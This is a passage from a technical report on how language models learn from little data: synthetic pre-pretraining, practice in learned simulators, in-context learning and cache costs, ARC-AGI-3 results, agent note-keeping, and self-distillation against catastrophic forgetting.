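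Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that the advantage from automata data depends on a weak baseline. They reproduced one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. Reducing the spread of the random numbers in the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02 then improved the ordinary model by 9 percent, and the two methods became indistinguishable. They didn't search again for the best amount of automata data under the new setting, so automata might still help a little.

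They also tested how to spend a fixed computing budget, using automata, sequences of nested brackets and other material:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra computing for artificial data, 50 million or 100 million tokens of text | Automata and brackets lower the loss |
| Extra computing for artificial data, 1 billion tokens of text | No gain over the best ordinary model |
| Fixed computing, 100 million tokens of text | More passes over the text work better |
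| Fixed computing, plentiful text | Artificial data never significantly lowers the loss |
| 881-million-parameter model, 50 billion tokens in total | No gain from automata or brackets |

A few scores on other tests improved at the smallest budgets, but using web text in the early stage worked about as well as using the artificial material.

Automata may have beaten real text in Lee and colleagues' comparison because of how they ran it. They treated the early text as a separate stage, so they restarted the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made the final loss worse when both stages used text, so they didn't restart the optimiser for their own comparison model.

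The models also began to forget the artificial patterns as soon as training on language started. When artificial data made up 5 percent of every batch throughout training, the models stayed good at predicting it, but this didn't significantly improve their predictions of language.

A second independent test gave similar results. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained small models on artificial material and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Piano music, artificial grammars and moderately complex automata all lowered the loss. With the best of these, a model reached the ordinary model's final loss using about 60 percent as many tokens, including the artificial ones. But English Wikipedia worked far better than any of them as early training material, and the artificial material made little consistent difference to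 scores on language tests.

Even random numbers lowered the loss slightly in that study, though they contain no rules to learn. This supports the suspicion that part of the gain comes from moving the weights to a better starting point. That may not explain the whole gain, because Lee and colleagues found that automata also beat a starting point that imitated simple statistics of trained weights.

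A modest benefit remains for a developer who has spare computing power and about as much text as a child hears. Stern and colleagues tested no model above 1 billion parameters, so the results at 3 billion are still unexplained. But their fitted curves showed no sign that artificial data becomes more useful with scale, and anyone claiming that it does should first improve the baseline's initial weights.

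### Practising in a learned simulator

In games and robotics, interaction is usually the scarce resource. A robot can make only so many movements in a day, however much computing power its developer has. A system can get more practice by trying out actions in a world model learned from recorded interactions and learning from the predicted results.

*EfficientZero*, from 2021, looks ahead through possible sequences of moves in this way before making a real one. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says it would likely beat a human novice if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It would do so without the knowledge of objects and spaces that people bring to a new game. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous movements, such as those of simulated robots. With 50,000 to 200,000 interactions, it did much better than DreamerV3, another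 system with a world model, across several kinds of task.

Minecraft is a harder test because every game takes place in a new, unlimited world. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first system to find one without human examples or a preset series of easier tasks. All the agents in that study succeeded within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours if each step is one of the game's 20 updates a second.

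DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the real game without practising there. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learned a world model with 2 billion parameters from recordings of play and practised inside that model. With a hundredth of the data, it did much better than an earlier OpenAI system that had also learned offline. It also beat agents that only imitated the recorded actions, so the imagined practice helped. The recordings still mattered, because they showed skilled play that DreamerV3 had to discover for itself.

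Patel notes that EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one, which raises the question of whether it really learns from less data. Byrnes, who insists on counting all of AlphaZero's 40 million games, considers such methods somewhat beside the point when comparing AI systems with people. But he calls them helpful and important for a developer with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data. A system that has to learn on the job is in the same situation. A company doesn't care how many mistakes the system makes in simulation, provided that the company can afford the computing.

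Language model developers have had less reason to use learned simulators. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes points out that many language model training environments are ordinary programs, and running a program often takes less compute and is more accurate than simulating it with a learned model. A learned simulator is more useful when the real step is slow, as with a large training run.

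### Practice environments for a particular job

Patel proposes that a model should build practice environments for its own job after release, which he calls "dreaming". He imagines a command that a user would give at the end of a long session, much as users of existing tools can ask for a summary. The command would use a huge amount of computing to turn what the model had seen into simulated tasks. The model would then attempt these tasks many times and update its weights with what worked. Patel considers this much more speculative than self-distillation, but thinks that if it worked, it would be a fourth way to turn computing into capability, alongside pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

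A model that processes a company's invoices could write an imitation of the accounting software, invent invoices like those it has handled and check its results with a program. Past invoices would supply correct answers, and the rules would mostly stay the same. Current models may already program well enough to build much of this. Patel adds that rebuilding whole applications would also be good training in programming. Forethought argues that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, which also favours the plan.

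Now suppose the model negotiates with the company's suppliers. The environment would have to predict how each supplier reacts, and the model might have seen only a few negotiations. If the simulated suppliers give in too easily, the model will learn to push too hard, and more practice would make it worse at real negotiations.

A simulator reduces the need for real data only if the environment is easier to learn than the skill. Chess meets this condition, since its rules fit on a page but playing well takes years. In an election or a court case, knowing how people will react is much of the skill. Pre-training gives a model general knowledge of how people behave, but the model would still have to learn about the particular voters or judge involved from little evidence. It could test its simulator on real cases it had set aside, but a handful of cases would reveal only large mistakes.

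In the experiments with generated text, EntiGraph stayed close to a source document and made few errors, while the freer generator made more, especially when it had learned from less text. This suggests that an environment that replays recorded cases with small changes would be more reliable than one that simulates an entirely made-up market.

Long projects are also hard to simulate, because a simulator that predicts every small action over several months has many chances to go wrong. People plan in larger steps, such as hiring a lawyer or opening a shop. The same participant in the discussion with Byrnes considers this ability crucial to efficient planning and knows of few designs that connect it to how a system chooses actions. Language can describe steps of any size, so language models may be a good basis for a simulator that predicts in larger steps, but the Atari and Minecraft experiments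 don't test this.

Forethought suggests that AI researchers, human or artificial, could instead use virtual tasks to discover a more sample-efficient learning algorithm and then apply it to real jobs. It argues that algorithms transfer better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both chess and Go, but a network trained on one game plays the other poorly. But a computer can replay both games perfectly, so this example doesn't show that the algorithm would work where nobody can repeat an attempt. Forethought's other example, the transformer, works for text, images and sound, but usually when trained on plenty of data. Forethought expects researchers to check new algorithms on some real tasks as well, and those checks would matter more than success in simulation.

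Cost may limit Patel's version even where the simulator is accurate, because a simulator of one company's work mainly benefits that company. A large firm might pay for thousands of simulated attempts at a task its staff do every day, but for a task that comes up twice a year, putting the old records in the model's context would be cheaper.

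## Learning within a session without changing the weights

A model that reads last year's invoices at the start of a session can use them immediately, without a simulator or another training run. No other kind of learning in current systems needs so little new data. But whatever the model learns this way has to stay in its context, which takes a lot of memory.

### How attention uses new information

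In a transformer, in-context learning works mainly through attention. For every token in the session, each attention layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far. The better the match, the more the value $v_i$ contributes to the layer's output:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \quad \text{where } a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

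and $d$ is the number of entries in each key.

Suppose a company handbook in the context says that Priya approves large invoices. After the model has read that sentence just once, its queries can match the sentence's keys when it processes a large invoice, and the matching values bring Priya's name into the calculation.

Patel calls these stored keys and values "fast weights". A simplified version of attention, without the exponential, shows why:

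$$\sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q$$

The bracket on the right is a grid of numbers that multiplies the query, as an ordinary layer of weights would. Each new token changes the grid in a single step. Training, by contrast, changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so each step has to be small and learning a new fact usually takes many examples. Full attention gives every token its own entry, so storing a new token doesn't alter the others.

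All this still depends on pre-training, because the ordinary weights determine which queries match which keys. Knoche compares this to a child hearing the word "zebra" for a striped, horse-shaped animal. The child already divides the world into animals and objects, so they only have to attach a label.

### Six months in the context

If a model learns so quickly from its context, developers may never need to change its weights after release. Patel describes and then disputes this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, imagining a context that grows to hold an employee's first six months on the job. The view's supporters point out that researchers have already lengthened contexts greatly, and that more computing power has solved many language-processing problems that once looked fundamental.

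One of Patel's objections to long contexts is that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, not by accumulating perfect records. He says that some people with extraordinary recall of random numbers or syllables have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. This argument is weak, because a model already has abstractions in its weights and doesn't lose them by also keeping a record. His objection about memory is stronger, but it matters only if models can learn a job from context.

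### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzle benchmark based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, tests how quickly a system learns something new. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and gets no reward for partial progress, so it has to experiment to find out what the objects are, what each action does and how to win.

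The scoring compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take. Before the launch, the organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline, and loses credit where it needs more. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so it is somewhat more demanding than the typical player's performance. The score does not depend on how much computing the system does between actions.

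At launch in March 2026, the best verified score was about 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves. Under this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

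| Astra's reasoning effort | Notes only (percent) | Reasoning state preserved (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The weights are the same in both columns. Astra did much better under the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none than it did with maximum effort and notes alone. So most of its failures under the standard harness probably came from losing information it had already gathered, not from being unable to work out the game.

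OpenAI had found the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning the official harness discarded after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run with different settings in which the model solved all six levels of a game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard setup, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether that setup lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. The rise from 7.8 to 30.2 percent in July may therefore overstate how much more capable the newer model was.

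Astra also learned efficiently when it kept its reasoning. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

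Scores have risen further since then. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. The list mixes results from different harnesses, since Astra's score comes from one that preserves the model's reasoning. For the standard harness, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. His figures for the other harness match ARC Prize's list, but his article is the only source here for the standard ones.

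These results are strong evidence that current models can learn quickly from a small amount of new experience, but weaker evidence about whether they could learn a job. The human testers spent only about ten minutes on each game, attempting around nine in a 90-minute session. The games are also deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end, and what a player learns in one is of limited use in the next. The action count leaves out any practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's definition would include, and the laboratories haven't published enough to correct for this.

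### Following new rules from documents

In many jobs the rules are already written down, and the difficulty is finding and applying the right ones. τ-Knowledge, a 2026 benchmark by Shi and colleagues, tests this in an imaginary bank. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a model serves customers played by a second model, and has to search about 700 connected policy documents to find out what it may do and which tools it can use. It passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

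In published results, frontier models handle around 25 percent of customers correctly at the first attempt. When the researchers put the documents containing the relevant rules directly into the prompt, the best models still handled only about 40 percent correctly. Difficulty finding the documents therefore explains only some of the failures.

The bank results contrast sharply with those on ARC-AGI-3, though they may not include the newest models. One likely reason is that a game shows the effect of each move, so a player can notice a mistaken idea and correct it. A bank clerk who enters the wrong type of account may see nothing wrong on the screen. Tasks like this depend on reading many conditions correctly the first time, and a longer context wouldn't help with that.

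### What a thousand hours of context would take

A model avoids recalculating the keys and values of earlier tokens by storing them in what engineers call the key-value cache. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and for each token every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes a number:

$$80 \times (8+8) \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

This is Patel's 320 kilobytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits. Pre-training compressed 15 trillion tokens into the same model's 70 billion 16-bit weights, which is 0.075 bits per token. Dividing the first figure by the second gives his ratio of about 35 million.

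Six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour and one token per word, that is 2 million tokens, which need a cache of about 640 gigabytes. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. According to Knoche, a typical server for a frontier model has eight chips with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. This one session would fill more than half of that memory, which a company would normally share among many users.

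The real figure could be far larger, because 2,000 words an hour covers only language. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. A model that watched a screen for 1,000 hours would collect a billion tokens, and its cache would need 320 terabytes. Agents that read program files and error messages also process text much faster than people do. Patel hopes that by the end of 2027 a context will hold a week of work. At 2,000 tokens an hour, a 40-hour week would take only 80,000 tokens, which current models can already handle, so he must be expecting much heavier use.

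Computation grows as well. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading 2 million tokens takes about 2 trillion comparisons for each set of queries in each layer. The model then has to read the whole cache again for each new token it writes.

Much of the pre-training text repeats the same patterns, which a model can store once, while the cache gives every occurrence of "the" its own entry. The ratio of 35 million therefore doesn't mean that context holds 35 million times as much knowledge. Identifying a token takes only about 16 bits, so the cache is about 160,000 times the size of the text it represents. Saved as text, the 1,000 hours would fit in about 4 megabytes. A system can therefore keep the text and process it again when necessary. It needs far more memory only if it keeps all of the text ready for use at once.

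### Making the context cheaper

Engineers can shrink the cache in several ways. Llama 3 70B already lets eight sets of queries share each set of keys and values, which cuts its cache to an eighth of the size. Rounding the stored numbers from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the 640 gigabytes to 160. Cache compaction replaces many entries with fewer that produce nearly the same outputs. Replacing every ten entries with one would reduce the 160 gigabytes to 16, if this could be done without much loss.

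Some designs store only a fixed-size grid like the one in the simplified formula for attention. Their memory use doesn't grow during a session, but new information starts to interfere with old. With keys of 128 numbers, a grid can keep at most 128 associations completely separate. Beyond that, recalling one also brings back traces of others. Full attention gets most of its sample efficiency from not having to share space between associations, so heavy compression brings back some of the interference that occurs in ordinary weights.

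Sparse attention instead reduces computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, such as the most recent and a few that a quick search picks out. This saves a lot of work in a long session but little memory, unless the system permanently deletes the entries it skips. The search can also miss a sentence that matters. Patel regards sparse attention and cache compaction as working ideas, and doesn't think the network's design is the main obstacle to learning on the job.

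Many products use a simpler method called compaction, in which the model summarizes the older part of a session and continues from the summary. Tablan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 percent of the facts and silently dropped instructions about how the model should behave. These losses don't always matter, since Astra's near-perfect game scores also involved compaction. A player can safely forget most of the moves that didn't help. But in an office, an exception that a manager mentioned in March may be irrelevant until September, and a summary written in April could omit it because nothing yet shows that it will be needed.

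### Accuracy in a long context

Even with unlimited memory, a model may use a long context badly. The shares $a_i$ in the attention formula always add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take something away from relevant ones. Suppose that one token matters and that its match with the query, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, is higher than everyone else's by $s$. In a context of $n$ tokens, its share is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

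If $s$ is 10, the important token gets 69 percent of the attention in a context of 10,000 tokens, but only about 1 percent in a context of 2 million. For the token to keep its share, $s$ would have to rise by about 5.3, the natural logarithm of the 200-fold increase in context length. Real models have many layers and can learn to produce larger differences, so this calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't predict how badly any particular model will do.

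Models can learn this only from long examples, which take a lot of compute to train on. That fits Amodei's explanation for why models get worse when a session is longer than anything in their training. It also weakens the claim that a bigger window is all a model needs. Six months of experience would be useful only if the model had been trained to use material from months earlier, and developers have few training tasks of that length.

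### Notes from one session to the next

Notes avoid most of these drawbacks, because an agent can search them and load only the relevant ones into its context. Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent with fixed weights can learn this way, in the same study that describes the bank benchmark. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the note-keeping system used in the experiment.

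The agent attempted each of the 97 bank tasks four times. It tried every task once before trying any a second time, and the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a rule like "when the customer does this, then do that". One version of the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but wasn't allowed to guess the right answer. A second version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and a program rejected its rule if the rule left out an essential detail, such as the name of a product. A version without notes could search the same 700 policy documents as the others.

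| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 6.4 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Notes from success or failure alone | 10.3 percent | not tested |
| Notes from corrections | 17.0 percent | 39.7 percent |
| The other model's notes from corrections | 28.9 percent | 31.4 percent |

These are averages over all four attempts. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 successes on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth, and Mistral Large, a weaker model with openly released weights, went from 9 to 23. Without notes, neither model improved from one attempt to the next. The models learned from only one correction per failure, which is extremely data-efficient compared with updating weights.

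It is also narrow, in that notes about one customer's problem didn't measurably help with a different problem. By the later tasks of the first round, the notes contained rules from most of the earlier tasks, yet success at the first attempt was about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. That is plausible, but it means the experiment measured how well an agent handles a situation it has met before. They argue that the agent isn't just looking up stored answers, since it has to recognise the situation in a new conversation and the rules work for a different model, although they didn't test it on unseen kinds of task.

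More surprisingly, the agent often failed when its notes contained the answer. On the fourth attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 60 percent of the tasks for which it had received a correction, and Mistral Large failed nearly 80 percent. A note helps only if the agent searches for it, recognises that it applies and carries out every step correctly. The study doesn't report how often the agent failed at each of these.

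Mistral Large was also unreliable on tasks it had just solved. With notes from corrections, it solved such a task again at the next attempt 65 percent of the time. Without notes, it still did so 61 percent of the time, because some tasks are easier than others. With notes based only on success or failure, the rate was 88 percent, but the model solved far fewer tasks. Some notes may have done harm. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one task three times out of four without notes, every time with Mistral Large's notes, and never with its own. A result from one task could be chance, but Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule general enough to be useful can also be wrong in a situation that looks similar.

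They ran each condition only once, and the agent always received correct, immediate and complete feedback. In a real bank, a customer might accept a wrong answer, and the agent would record it as a success. The study doesn't show how much such errors would reduce the gains.

### What notes can carry

Notes have a clear advantage over both a cache and a change to the weights because a different model can read them, so a company could replace its model and keep the old one's notes. Mistral Large scored 28.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, better than it did with its own notes even by the fourth attempt, when it reached 24 percent. Much of the difference arose because Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, had solved nearly twice as many tasks, so its notes covered more of them.

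In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept its notes very compact by inventing a shorthand, which recorded where each control was, how long each moving part was and which changes to make in what order. When ARC Prize also let it run programs, it wrote small libraries for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen. Zeng and colleagues built their whole system around this approach, with models that write the rules of a game as a program, test it against past observations and plan with it. They report a score of 99 percent on the public games, although ARC Prize hasn't verified the figure and their procedure reruns low-scoring games with another model and keeps the better score.

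An agent can save a procedure for reconciling accounts as a program, which the next agent can run exactly as written, whereas a written tip can't convey a procedure exactly. Patel's comparison with saxophone students who pass each other advice therefore applies only in part. It still holds for skills that nobody knows how to write down, such as sensing from a supplier's emails that a deal is about to fall through. An agent could save the emails as examples, but it would have to find and reread them every time.

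The collection also becomes harder to manage as it grows. Tablan and colleagues cite a study of ageing agents that describes two problems: similar notes interfere with each other, and agents fail to update everything that depends on a changed fact. Spark tries to limit both by merging duplicates, removing old notes and reconciling conflicts, but an experiment with 97 tasks and four rounds is too short to show whether that would work for years. A person who learns that the finance department has moved doesn't have to find and correct every memory of the old office, but an agent that relies on notes has to correct every note that mentions it, unless the agent can write what it knows into its weights.

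## Experiments that write new experience into the weights

Suppose a manager tells a model during a session that Priya has to approve any invoice above €10,000. The model follows the rule for the rest of the session because the instruction is in its context. For the model to follow it next week without a reminder in its context, someone has to change its weights, most obviously by fine-tuning it on the transcript.

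But fine-tuning on a transcript makes every token in it more probable. The model only has to learn the rule the manager explained, yet it also learns to reproduce the manager's greeting, the suppliers' names and the mistaken payment that led to the explanation.

An update succeeds only if the model can apply the rule in situations the transcript doesn't cover, such as a €12,000 invoice from a new supplier. The model must also still be able to apply the rule after later updates, and it must not get worse at anything else, for example by starting to send Priya every €50 invoice.

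### Catastrophic forgetting

Later updates can damage earlier knowledge because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. A training step adjusts the weights to better predict the new text, and the calculation doesn't account for the effect on other subjects. Pre-training mixes subjects together, so a step that damages the model's knowledge of chemistry is soon followed by a chemistry text that repairs it. Work doesn't arrive mixed like this, so a model that handles invoices in March and contracts in April gets no practice with invoices while it learns about contracts.

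Fine-tuning a model on transcripts can make it much worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the chatbot answers from a collection of real conversations. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, its win rate fell from 37.9 to 18.9 percent. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 81.9 to 73.2 percent. This was partly because of the data, since some of the answers came from older and weaker chatbots, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A model trained on its own transcripts wouldn't be imitating a weaker model, but it would still learn to repeat its mistakes.

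### On-policy self-distillation

The model in the example already behaves correctly when the rule is in its context. On-policy self-distillation uses the model with the context to teach the model without it:

1. The student gets a task, such as processing a €12,000 invoice, without the context. It writes an answer.
2. The teacher is the same model with the context. It reads the same task and the student's answer, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
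3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $x$ is the task, $c$ is the context, $y$ is the answer that the student wrote, $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. The sum measures how far the student is from the teacher, and on average it is zero only when they agree. In practice, the researchers got better results from a variant that weights the disagreements by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.

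Suppose the student's answer begins "I'll pay". The student gave "pay" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, which has the rule in its context, gives it 0.03. The logarithm of the ratio is about 3, so training strongly reduces the probability of "pay" and raises that of words like "ask". At most other positions the two models' probabilities are similar, so the update barely changes the student. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole answer a single pass or fail, without showing which word was wrong. Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that self-distillation also works where no program can check the answer, as long as the model can learn the right thing from its context.

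The method is "on-policy" because the student practises on its own answers and gets corrections for mistakes it actually makes. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the student on the same teacher's answers instead, it learned less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches on programming problems, and training on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and made it forget more.

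### When the student goes wrong early

A student reconciling a month of accounts might open the wrong ledger in its second step. Everything it writes afterwards depends on that step, so the teacher has to give feedback on text it would never have produced. The teacher can identify the original mistake, but Patel notes that its feedback on the rest of the attempt is no longer useful.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this prefix failure. After the mistake, the teacher's predictions become a mixture of two different continuations, which pull the student's weights in conflicting directions. According to *Pass the Baton* (2026), the effect is worst in long chains of reasoning, where one early mistake leads to a long stretch of misdirected text. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) lists similar findings for distillation from a separate teacher.

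Some researchers cut off each attempt after a fixed length. That might be acceptable for a mathematics problem, but the important decisions in a long office task may come late. Others let the teacher and student take turns writing, token by token. Jiang and colleagues have the teacher revise the student's attempt, keeping it close to what the student might have written, and then train the student on the revision. This improved average accuracy in mathematics, and programming results were competitive. The teacher must still detect the mistake, which is harder in a job where the consequences take weeks to appear.

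### Three skills in a row

Shenfeld and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions, choose the right software tool for a request, and reason about clinical cases. The teacher's context was an expert's answer to the question. With it, the teacher chose the right tool every time, compared with 42 percent of the time without it. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and judged the reasoning valid in all of them, which suggests that the teacher was not just copying the expert's answer.

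When the model learned the three skills one after another, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill began to decline as soon as training moved on to the next. One likely reason is that the teacher stays close to what the model already does. On the researchers' measure of distance from the original model's predictions, the teacher scored 0.68 and the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 1.26.

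Self-distillation also kept a model reasoning before it answered. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with example answers that showed no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, while self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7 percent.

The method works better with larger models because the teacher has to be good at learning from context. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters did 4 and 7 points better. If that trend continues, frontier models should benefit more. The method takes about 2.5 times the computing of ordinary fine-tuning and four times the training time. The student also produced odd responses, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it had no text,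 until the researchers excluded the first few tokens from training.

These are real skills, but the model learned them from collections of expert answers, which an ordinary working session doesn't contain. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations and imperfect examples to future work, and say that some forgetting remains. They also had trouble teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already use it, which suggests that self-distillation is better at adjusting existing behaviour than at replacing it. In a later study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *iSDFT* (2026), self-distillation over a series of tasks increased forgetting, so training a model on its own outputs doesn't by itself protect it from forgetting.

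### Facts learned together and one at a time

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters that happened after its pre-training. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, from which they generated about five times as many tokens of questions and answers. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, did not name a disaster.

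| Method | Every detail correct (percent) | Indirect questions correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as putting the article in the prompt. However, the model learned all these facts in one round of training, while a deployed model would encounter new ones over months.

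*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case by teaching Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one at a time. Most contradicted general knowledge. One described a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and merged it into the model before starting on the next. Some test questions required the model to state a fact, and others to use it, such as by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After teaching the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the model on the previous 19.

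| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the earlier 19 (percent) |
|---|---|
| The same sentence in two formats, repeated | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46 |
| Self-distillation on the teacher's answers | 13 |
| Self-distillation on the student's own answers | 27 to 31 |

Repetition mainly taught the model to recite facts. Immediately after learning a fact this way, it often mentioned the fact in its answer but got the question wrong. Varied examples, which reworded the fact or stated a consequence of it, almost eliminated this problem. With a second set of invented facts, repetition left 2.9 percent and varied examples left 36.8 percent.

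Self-distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning in the study by Shenfeld and colleagues but lost to it here. The model's size, 4 billion parameters, may be part of the reason, since Shenfeld and colleagues saw the method fail at close to that size. The varied examples also came from Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model than the 4-billion-parameter teacher. A company could buy such examples, so the comparison is fair in practice, but it doesn't show which method learns more from the same information.

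How well the model retained a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught later facts. In a separate test, they taught it one fact and then ten others. When they taught the ten by repetition, the model later answered 8 to 9 percent of the questions about the first fact correctly. When they used varied examples, it answered 44 to 48 percent correctly, however it had learned the first fact. O'Neill and colleagues warn that repetition also changes the weights more, so part of the advantage of varied examples may come from changing them less.

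The model had not completely lost the facts it could no longer use. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet a plain statement of the fact typically kept 69 percent of the probability it had gained in training. Roughly 69 percent of the model's wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later, so it often seems to answer with something it learned more recently. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, in which a network with limited capacity discards old information to make room for new. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation here, because 20 sentences need very little of a network with 4 billion weights.

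Training on the varied examples also damaged other abilities. After 20 facts, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. Given a fact in its prompt that it had never trained on, the model used it correctly 73.9 percent of the time, down from 83.3 percent. This decline could be a problem for self-distillation, which depends on a teacher that uses its context well. If each update makes the model slightly worse at this, the next update will have a slightly worse teacher.

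When the relevant fact was in its prompt, the original model answered 91 percent of the questions acceptably, though by a more lenient standard. For 20 facts, a short list in the context is clearly better than any of these updates. Writing facts into the weights makes sense only when there are too many to list, and nobody has shown that these methods would still work with that many.

### Limiting what an update can change

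If forgetting comes from changing weights that the model needs for something else, one remedy is to change fewer of them. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, leaves a large grid of weights fixed and adds to it the product of two narrow grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, the adapter that O'Neill and colleagues used would train 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in the full grid, yet it didn't prevent forgetting. They also penalised each new adapter for overlapping with earlier ones, which reduced the overlap by more than half but raised accuracy only from 44.4 to 46.7 percent, too little to count as an improvement.

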